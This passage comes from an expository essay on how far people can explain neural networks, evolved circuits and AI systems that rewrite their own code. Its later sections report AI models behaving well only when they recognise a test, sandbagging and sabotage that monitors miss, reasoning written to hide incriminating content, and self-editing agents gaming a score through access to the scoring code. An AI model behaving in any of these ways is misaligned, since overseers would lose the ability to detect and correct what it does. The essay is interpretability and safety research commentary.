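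Clune and colleagues ran 50 searches that rewarded only correct answers and 50 that also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections. This added preference affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each search lasted 25,000 generations.

They measured how separate the parts were with a number called Q, which is the share of connections that stay inside a module minus the share expected if the connections were random. For example, suppose there are two groups of three friends, everyone knows the others in their own group, and one friendship links the groups. Six of the seven friendships are within a group, a share of about 0.86. If the same people made friends at random, the expected share would be 0.5, so Q is about 0.36. If all six people knew each other, no way of dividing them into groups would give a Q above zero.

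| Result | Correct answers only | Also charged for connections |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Searches that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Searches with one unit that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to a new question | 65 | 3 |

For the last row, the researchers took networks that already answered perfectly and changed the question to whether there was an object on either side.

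They also looked for the best network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity. Perfect networks turned up almost everywhere, including among those with heavily penalized, tangled wiring, so rewarding only correct answers does not push a search away from tangled networks. The perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular. Including the penalty in the score produced modules, but making mutations that delete connections ten times as common as those that add them did not.

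Clune and colleagues add that modules make evolved networks easier to understand. This is plausible, but they measured the networks' structure and did not test whether people could explain them. Penalizing connections raised the modularity score, Q, even on a task that requires combining information from all eight pixels. An analyst could therefore be misled by assuming that each cluster of connections has a separate job. The networks were also tiny, with at most 129 adjustable numbers. Penalizing wires would not have removed the influence between disconnected cells in Thompson's chip.

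In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found that penalising connections also leads to modules nested inside larger modules. Without the penalty, the networks did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks. The hierarchical networks adapted faster, which suggests that Simon was right about the advantage of hierarchy. The results also suggest that evolution may not find hierarchy unless something else favours it.

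Nerve fibres take energy to build and use, and Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that animal nervous systems keep the total length of their wiring short. If this favours modules in living brains too, a copied brain may be easier to divide into parts than most artificial networks that evolved without pressure to limit their wiring.

### Changing the goal in parts

Modules can also evolve without a penalty for connections. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon reported that logic circuits became modular when the goal changed every 20 generations, as long as each new goal combined the same smaller problems in a different way. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular.

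Suppose the goal alternates between finding an object on both sides and finding one on either side. A network with two separate detectors can switch by changing only the step that combines their outputs, whereas a network without this separation may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the changing goals guide the population towards designs that need only a few changes to solve each goal well, and these designs seem to be modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues studied this effect mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). Evolution can also be much faster with such changing goals than with a constant one.

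To use this method deliberately, somebody has to think of several goals that share the same smaller problems, which is already part of the work of dividing up the task. Penalizing connections requires no such insight, and Clune and colleagues found that it produced more modularity than changing goals did when the goals changed too slowly. Combining the two methods produced the most modularity.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

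The path a search takes may also affect how easily its results can be read. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program produced a new generation of altered copies. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. Nobody set a goal for the site as a whole.

A small neural network drew each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The networks started very small and occasionally gained a unit or a connection. One line of descent included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and after 74 generations it produced one that looked like a skull.

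Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout, filled it with random numbers and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps, until its picture of the skull was effectively identical.

In networks like these, every unit's output is also a picture, so researchers can see how each network builds the skull. In the evolved network, the pictures become symmetrical early on, and separate units control the overall shape and features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are patchworks of fine patterns, and only the final one is symmetrical.

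Kumar and colleagues then varied one number at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one number opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In a network that drew an apple, changing one number swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, similar changes mostly produced distortions that didn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Two much simpler programs show how identical pictures can change so differently when the programs behind them are altered. Both draw eyes at x = −3 and x = 3. The first squares x and draws an eye wherever the result is 9, while the second has a separate instruction for each eye. Changing the 9 to 16 in the first program moves both eyes outwards, to −4 and 4, but changing one number in the second moves only one eye.

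Kumar and colleagues call a network's internal representation *fractured* if it splits one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, into disconnected pieces. They call it *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the colour of the stem in the trained network's apple changed with the background. Explaining a fractured, entangled network requires explaining each piece and all the ways the pieces interfere.

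This evidence comes from only three pictures and very small networks, and the researchers judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. They also chose the published examples to show both methods at their best, though they tried to keep the examples representative and released the full set. But earlier research led by Joost Huizinga found that orderly control over a picture was common in Picbreeder's networks, so the skull is probably not an exception.

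The trained network might have been orderly in a way that can't be seen by varying one number at a time, for example if each feature depended on a combination of numbers. To test this, Kumar and colleagues varied random combinations of numbers. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one still became distorted. Networks made of a more standard kind of unit were also disorganised.

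These results don't show that evolution produces clearer networks than gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to try to re-evolve particular pictures from the site, scoring candidates by how closely they resembled the target. One target, a crescent, had originally evolved in 12 generations, with a network of seven units and seven connections. Eleven of the 20 attempts to re-evolve it succeeded, but they took an average of 3,500 generations and produced networks with about 20 units and 26 connections. None of the 20 attempts to re-evolve the skull succeeded within 30,000 generations.

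Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the fixed target. The doughnut and the dish don't look much like a skull, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them and adds small patches that improve the match. The result is good evidence that evolution can also produce needlessly complicated networks when it pursues a fixed target. But Woolley and Stanley measured the size of the networks and did not vary single numbers in them, so Kumar and colleagues treat the result only as a hint of fracture.

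Picbreeder also differed from both experiments in having human judges. People tend to like symmetry, and Picbreeder's visitors could reward it long before a skull appeared. They also chose among altered copies, so a picture was more likely to have descendants if small changes to its network produced other attractive pictures. Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this when they varied the numbers. The visitors' taste may have been a fitness function that indirectly rewarded orderly responses to change. An automatic search with no target and no human judges would help show how much of the order came from their taste.

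The difference between the two skull networks, like the differences among the three models of neuron C, appears only when somebody intervenes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point about fractured representations in general. The difference matters to someone who plans to modify or retrain the network, but not to someone who only wants the picture.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. When they asked GPT-3, an early model, to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it was right all three times. When they used the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. This suggests that GPT-3 did not use a single procedure for adding, although six answers are not much evidence. GPT-4 answers correctly whatever the objects are. It may have one general procedure, or enough separate pieces to cover all these cases, and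 we can't tell which from its answers alone.

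## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

Researchers have put far more work into explaining trained neural networks than evolved circuits or copied brains, so these networks are the best available test of how well people can explain a system whose parts nobody designed.

### Gradient descent and evolution compared

An evolutionary search uses only the score of each candidate, whereas gradient descent also uses the slope of the error with respect to every adjustable number. In a network with a million numbers, finding those slopes by changing one number at a time would take a million test runs. Gradient descent gets them all from one calculation that takes only a few times as much computing as running the network once. This makes it practical to train networks with billions of numbers, where random changes would make very slow progress.

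Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly. Thompson's early score, which counted only whether a voltage was above or below a threshold, would have had a slope of zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent works on the network's arithmetic rather than on a particular piece of hardware, so a trained network doesn't normally depend on stray coupling between the parts of one chip. Anyone with a copy of the network can record everything that determines its answers, which Thompson could not do with his chip.

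Both processes leave a lot undecided. The one-number network described earlier had to learn to multiply by 5. If it had two numbers and multiplied its input by each in turn, 1 and 5 would work, and so would 2 and 2.5, or −10 and −0.5. The error is zero in each case, so reducing the error by gradient descent does not favor one pair over another. A large network allows far more choices of this kind.

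Many training runs use *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks every number and so acts like a penalty on the sum of their squares. The penalty would be 26 for 1 and 5, 10.25 for 2 and 2.5, and 100.25 for −10 and −0.5. Weight decay can also remove numbers that have no useful effect, whereas evolved programs tend to accumulate dead code. But the economical networks it favors aren't necessarily easy to understand. An ordinary measure of error, like an ordinary fitness function, doesn't account for whether a person could follow the result.

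*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to natural selection, because both are simple procedures that produce intricate mechanisms. The comparison seems fair for the results, even though the two procedures search very differently.

### More features than neurons

An obvious way to study a network is to find out what makes each neuron active. This sometimes works well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons found in the mid-2010s that track quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

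One likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is anything about the input that the network keeps track of. Two neurons can keep track of three features of a text like this:

| Feature of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a recipe | 1 | 0 |
| It is in French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
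| It contains computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the two results, and treats a negative total as zero. A French news report sets the neurons to −0.5 and 0.87. The check for French gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The checks for recipes and code each give about −0.5, which counts as zero, so the network correctly detects only French.

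The network detects features less well when they occur together. A French recipe sets the neurons to 0.5 and 0.87, the sum of two rows, and the checks detect both features at only half strength. If the recipe also contains computer code, the three rows cancel out and the network detects nothing. But hardly any French recipes contain computer code, so the network loses little by this arrangement and gains a third feature. Training that rewards only accuracy will tend to favour this arrangement. A network with thousands of neurons can represent many more features than it has neurons, and most pairs of features interfere with each other only slightly.

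The arrangement is misleading for anyone who studies one neuron at a time. If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the text may be in French or may contain code. If an experimenter silences neuron 1, the network no longer detects recipes at all, while its responses to French and code fall only from 1 to about 0.76. She may well call neuron 1 the recipe neuron, although it carries information about all three features.

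Barez and colleagues list superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues say it is thought to explain only part of the problem. If the hypothesis is right, it is fairly good news for analysts, because each feature in the table has a single clear meaning once somebody finds the right combination of neurons. The same may not be true of the fractured representations in the trained skull network.

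### A small network explained almost completely

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The numbers ran from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

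The network was a very small *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

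A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network uses something more like a set of dials. On one dial, increasing the number by 1 turns the hand by 14/113 of a full turn. Ignoring complete turns, 55 puts the hand at 92/113 and 71 puts it at 90/113. Adding the two rotations takes the hand to 69/113, the position of 13, which is 55 + 71 − 113.

The network never stores the angles themselves. It represents each number by sines and cosines and combines them with rules that many people learn at school, such as

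cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the hand. The score is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

One dial is not enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as well as the correct one, 13. On the dial with steps of 14/113 of a turn, 5 sits at 70/113, right next to 13, and scores 0.998. On the dial with steps of 35/113, 5 is almost exactly opposite 13 and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the correct answer gets a perfect score on all of them.

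Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a formula based on the five dials explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its answers were no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the intact network. These experiments are more informative than damaging a chip one transistor at a time, because the researchers had a specific mechanism to test.

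They also found that the dials had formed gradually, well before the network's answers to unfamiliar sums improved. That improvement came suddenly, when weight decay was removing the memorised answers, so anyone who watched only the test results would have thought that the ability itself had formed suddenly.

This was a favourable case because mathematicians already had the theory needed to recognise the method, and anybody who only wanted to predict the network's answers could have tried all 12,769 sums. Training on the same task can also produce a different mechanism. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers learn modular addition by one of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", so knowing only that a transformer learned the task isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

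### Tracing one answer through a large model

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in October 2024. Because a neuron can have several meanings, they trained a *replacement model*, which imitates much of the original's internal activity using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named features by looking at the texts that activate them, then drew a graph of how the active features influence each other when the model answers a particular prompt.

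When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Some of the influence skips intermediate steps, as it would if the model had memorised the answer.

The researchers then tested whether the original model worked the same way. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Texas was an intermediate step.

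But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even these successful graphs show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that the published examples are a biased sample. A similar success rate on prompts about state capitals would also be little evidence of how well we could understand a model that spends several hours writing software.

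Like a simulated brain, the replacement model may produce the right outputs by different means from the original. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who look for a mechanism of deception in a replacement model and find none, although the original could still contain one. Experiments on the original are a good way to check mechanisms that researchers think they have found, as with Texas and California, but they are much less likely to reveal mechanisms that the replacement model leaves out.

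### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, another team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a simpler way to read some of a model's internal activity. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the team calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that it wouldn't depend on any one context. Comparing the model's current activity with these patterns gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, the table of slopes it uses, and they call the activity it picks out the *J-space*.

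In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs an animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered four different questions. Its answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency. The four calculations therefore read the country from the same place, much as several parts of a program might use one shared variable, although nobody had designed the network to work this way.

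The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but it strongly influences what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the internal representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 percent of the whole, and the part outside. Replacing the part inside with another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an equally strong change to the part outside.

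The lens reveals little about the rest of the model's activity, which handles most of its routine processing. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

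Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, its results for the first third of the network are mostly unreadable, and nobody yet knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They therefore don't claim that the lens is enough to detect harmful plans. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might become routine and bypass the J-space.

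Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. However, the company has released code for the main methods, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, tries to reproduce a small example on a model that anyone can download.

### Giving up on complete explanations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In late 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched to narrower problems where it could measure its progress. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, presented the change on the team's behalf in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

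The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious research, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which, like the replacement model, re-express a network's activity using features that are mostly inactive. These still left out a significant part of the activity, and the team saw no sign that further work would fix this. It had also expected detectors based on these features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. Networks can also partly compensate when researchers disable a component. This hides what the component was doing, as with the two neurons that could each trigger a fly's escape jump.

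The team's main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want) had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The best pattern for this came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Like Thompson and Layzell, the researchers didn't need to understand what else was going on inside the model, and they understood very little of it.

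The DeepMind team's argument is about where another researcher would be most useful, and it partly depends on wanting results within about ten years. The team does not claim that complete reverse engineering is impossible, or that everyone should stop trying. The announcement is therefore better evidence that full explanations take a lot of work than that they are impossible. It also came before the work on the J-space, though that work explains only part of what a model does.

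A year later, Barez and colleagues similarly reported that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of input and are hard to apply to the largest models. The field also has no agreed way to choose between two explanations that fit the same experiments. They write that researchers have largely not tested the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer.

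### Reading what a model writes

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. People can read this text, known as a *chain of thought*, without special tools, but it doesn't reveal everything the model does to reach its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing the word "Texas", and a model can also write down reasons that had little to do with its answer.

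The text can still be part of how the model works. A standard transformer passes its activity through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row. Gurnee and colleagues explain that for a longer calculation, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back. In a long multiplication, for example, changing a digit in the written working may well change the answer. A person who monitors the text is therefore more likely to catch a scheme that takes many steps than one that takes only a few.

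OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's *monitorability*, roughly how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

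These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show more about what it can do than what it tends to do. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. We would expect this if long calculations still have to go through the text.

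A different network design could change that. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which send activity through some of the same layers more than once, so the model can do more steps internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this form of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

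### Which methods would work on other systems

Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers. Barez and colleagues note that some also work, with varying success, on networks that carry a running memory from one step to the next, as brains do. An emulation or an evolved network would need to meet different conditions for each method to work.

| Method | What it needs | Whole-brain emulation | Evolved system |
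|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing or replacing activity | Full access and repeatable runs | Should work once the emulation runs | Works in software, and only roughly on Thompson's chip |
| Training a replacement model | The same, plus activity recorded on a huge variety of inputs | Slow and expensive | Practical for many networks, but excessive for tiny ones |
| Jacobian lens | Known, smooth rules for every component, and outputs that people can name | Needs a substitute for abrupt spikes | Possible for smooth networks with suitable outputs |
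| Reading written reasoning | A system that has to write down its steps | Possible if the person works on paper | Only if the system uses language |

The makers of an emulation would know the rules for every component because they would have programmed them, even if those rules misdescribed real neurons. But the rules might not be smooth. In the earlier example of a leaky neuron, signals of strength 4 made it fire on the fourth signal. Signals of strength 4.01 would also make it fire on the fourth, so the slope is zero and the lens would record no effect. Researchers could get a useful slope by replacing the abrupt spike with a smooth curve, but this would slightly change the neuron, so they would have to check their conclusions on the original.

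Nobody knew all the physical rules that the components of Thompson's chip followed, which is a more basic obstacle to understanding it. An evolved network that runs as ordinary software doesn't have this problem.

It can also be hard to name what a pattern represents. Researchers could identify the Texas features because the texts that activated them were about Texas, a place they already knew. In an emulated person, an important pattern might stand for a childhood kitchen or a private joke that researchers wouldn't recognize. The person could help by telling them what she was thinking about when the pattern became active, and they could test her answer by suppressing the pattern and asking again.

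## AI systems designed or rewritten by other AI systems

People who can't explain a trained network can usually still explain the code that trained it, which Lillicrap and Kording recommend doing instead. If an AI system wrote the training code, or found the learning rule inside it, people may understand neither the training process nor the trained network. But people can understand a design without understanding the system that produced it. For example, a programmer can check a ten-line program that sorts a list of names without knowing how the language model that wrote it works.

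She can ask a language model about a strange line in a program it wrote, as she would ask a colleague, but its answer, like its written reasoning, may have little to do with what produced the line. How much this matters depends on what the AI system makes, which may be ordinary code, a learning rule or a new version of its own program.

### Readable code that nobody reads

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

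This is a company's report about its own product, and estimates for programmers in general are lower. In January, Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Both figures could be right, since few programmers work for companies that make AI coding tools.

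The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. But reviewers still have to deal with all of that code, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

Outside researchers have measured the same problem at a mid-sized software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally read before it goes in. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The developers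 started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over that period.

The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After controlling for other factors that affected all developers in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46 percent. By the end of this period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times.

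| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median length | 35 lines | 61 lines |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

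The effect on code quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on defects, failures in use or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was unusually well placed to benefit because it did not limit spending on commercial AI tools and had many new projects.

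None of these numbers show that the code was hard to understand. Suppose a company merges 3,000 unread changes a month, and a competent programmer needs 20 minutes to understand each one. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, so the company could solve the problem by hiring six or seven people. Hiring would have helped Thompson and Layzell much less, because the structure of their chip was itself hard to understand. But Schliesser's definition of opacity includes a time limit, so by that definition the unread code is opaque to a manager who has to approve it this afternoon.

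A shortage of time may also cause a lasting loss of understanding. Parnas's index programs and the microprocessor were easy to understand partly because people had kept the diagrams and remembered the reasons for the design. If nobody follows the changes as they arrive, an engineer repairing the program two years later may find clear code but nobody who knows why it works that way. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

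The evidence so far is mixed. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI tools weaken developers' understanding of their own code, but also a controlled experiment in which later developers found code written with AI no harder to maintain. Anthropic staff don't all agree about Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Both companies have turned to AI reviewers. Anthropic calculates that its own reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had checked every change. But Anthropic attributes that code to its human engineers, so the result is little evidence of how well Claude would notice Claude's mistakes. When the same model writes and reviews code, it may well introduce a security flaw it can't recognize and then approve it.

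### Learning rules found by machine

People normally write the learning rule used in reinforcement learning, the method that trained the digital sphinx's decoder. Suppose a game-playing program predicts it will win 6 more points. It makes a move, wins 1 point and now predicts it will win 8 more. The earlier prediction should have been closer to 9, the sum of 1 and 8, so the rule might move it a tenth of the way there, to 6.3. A person who reads this rule knows what each number means and why the prediction changes.

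Researchers at Google DeepMind have long tried to find such rules automatically. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the *value function*, the prediction of future reward that starts at 6 in the example. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presented a rule found by a machine that beat the ones people had written.

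This rule is itself a neural network. It takes a record of what a learning program did, predicted and scored, and calculates how the program's behaviour and predictions should change. Many programs learned by this rule in many different environments, and gradient descent adjusted the rule so that they would score higher. The researchers required the programs to make predictions but did not specify what some of those predictions would be about.

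A reader's summary, davidlxu's *Paper Notes* (2026), reports that the rule scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari video games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The summary also reports that the rule did well on three benchmarks that the search had not used, which are a better test because the search had used the same Atari games. A second rule, found with a more varied set of environments, did better still.

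Oh and colleagues found that the new predictions picked out important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and moments when the program would be more or less undecided about what to do. This explains what some of the predictions are for, but not how the rule combines them to determine what the program should learn, or when that might go wrong.

A discovered rule therefore weakens Lillicrap and Kording's case for understanding a network through its training code, since part of that code now runs a second trained network. People still choose the reward, so if a robot trained this way learned a dangerous habit, an engineer could check whether the reward was badly chosen. If the reward was fine, she might have to investigate the discovered rule as well as the robot.

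People can sometimes turn a discovered rule into one they understand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a search for a single function within an existing mathematical framework. The function limits how much a program's behaviour changes in one update. The researchers worked out what the learned function was doing and wrote a formula based on it, which achieved state-of-the-art results in simulated physical environments. The function was easier to explain than the DeepMind rule would be because the framework already specified its job, just as people had specified the job of the function they left for FunSearch to improve.

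A language model can also propose a learning rule directly as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with using evolution to produce rules that are opaque functions, because very little earlier work had compared such methods. If the two work about equally well on a problem, the code has the advantage that people can read it.

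### Agents that edit their own program

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents edit their own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof.

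An *agent* here is a language model together with an ordinary program that gives it instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeated the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
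2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the tasks and proposes an improvement to its program.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

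After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. According to Anthropic, the best models have since come close to the maximum on SWE-bench, so how the system improved now matters more than its scores.

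The archive seems to have helped. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the best version would have discarded them. When the researchers removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, a bad change made later progress harder. The gains soon levelled off when they had the original agent make every change.

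The improvements were also easy to understand. One agent replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with one that edits a single passage and reports an error if the passage is missing or appears more than once. It also wrote tests for the new tool. Other agents tried a task several times and used a language model to choose the best attempt. A human programmer could have made any of these changes. The changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5 percent.

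In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented a fault in which the language model falsely reports using a tool. One agent soon got a perfect score although the fault was still there. Another scored slightly lower but had reduced the fault. The system had recorded the first agent's ancestors and every change to their code, so the researchers could find the change responsible for the perfect score. They found that agents more often raised their scores without fixing the fault when they had access to the scoring code.

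As with GenProg, the problem came from the score, and readable code did not prevent it. But the readable code and stored history made it much easier to see what had happened.

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could produce increasingly complex logic that people can't interpret. The main score rewarded only solved tasks, not short or clear code. Eighty rounds are too few to show whether self-edited programs bloat as evolved ones do. The researchers suggest adding interpretability to the score, which would be similar to penalizing evolved networks for their connections. This would first require a good way to measure interpretability.

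The agents were readable partly because they could change only the program around the language model. The model itself stayed the same and remained opaque. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite the code that trains the model. With a complete history, readers could then see which line of the training code an agent had changed, but not what the change had done to billions of numbers in the new network. Anthropic describes a possible future in which today's rare cases of misaligned behaviour become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. No one has observed this, but the scenario shows why being able to read an edit may not be enough to understand the resulting model.

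Researchers have since built several variations. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent partly by its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). If one agent solves 40 percent of its tasks but its offspring solve about 30 percent, while another solves 35 percent and its offspring about 45 percent, the second may be the better parent. People can still understand this reason for keeping an agent, but they can't see it in the agent's code.

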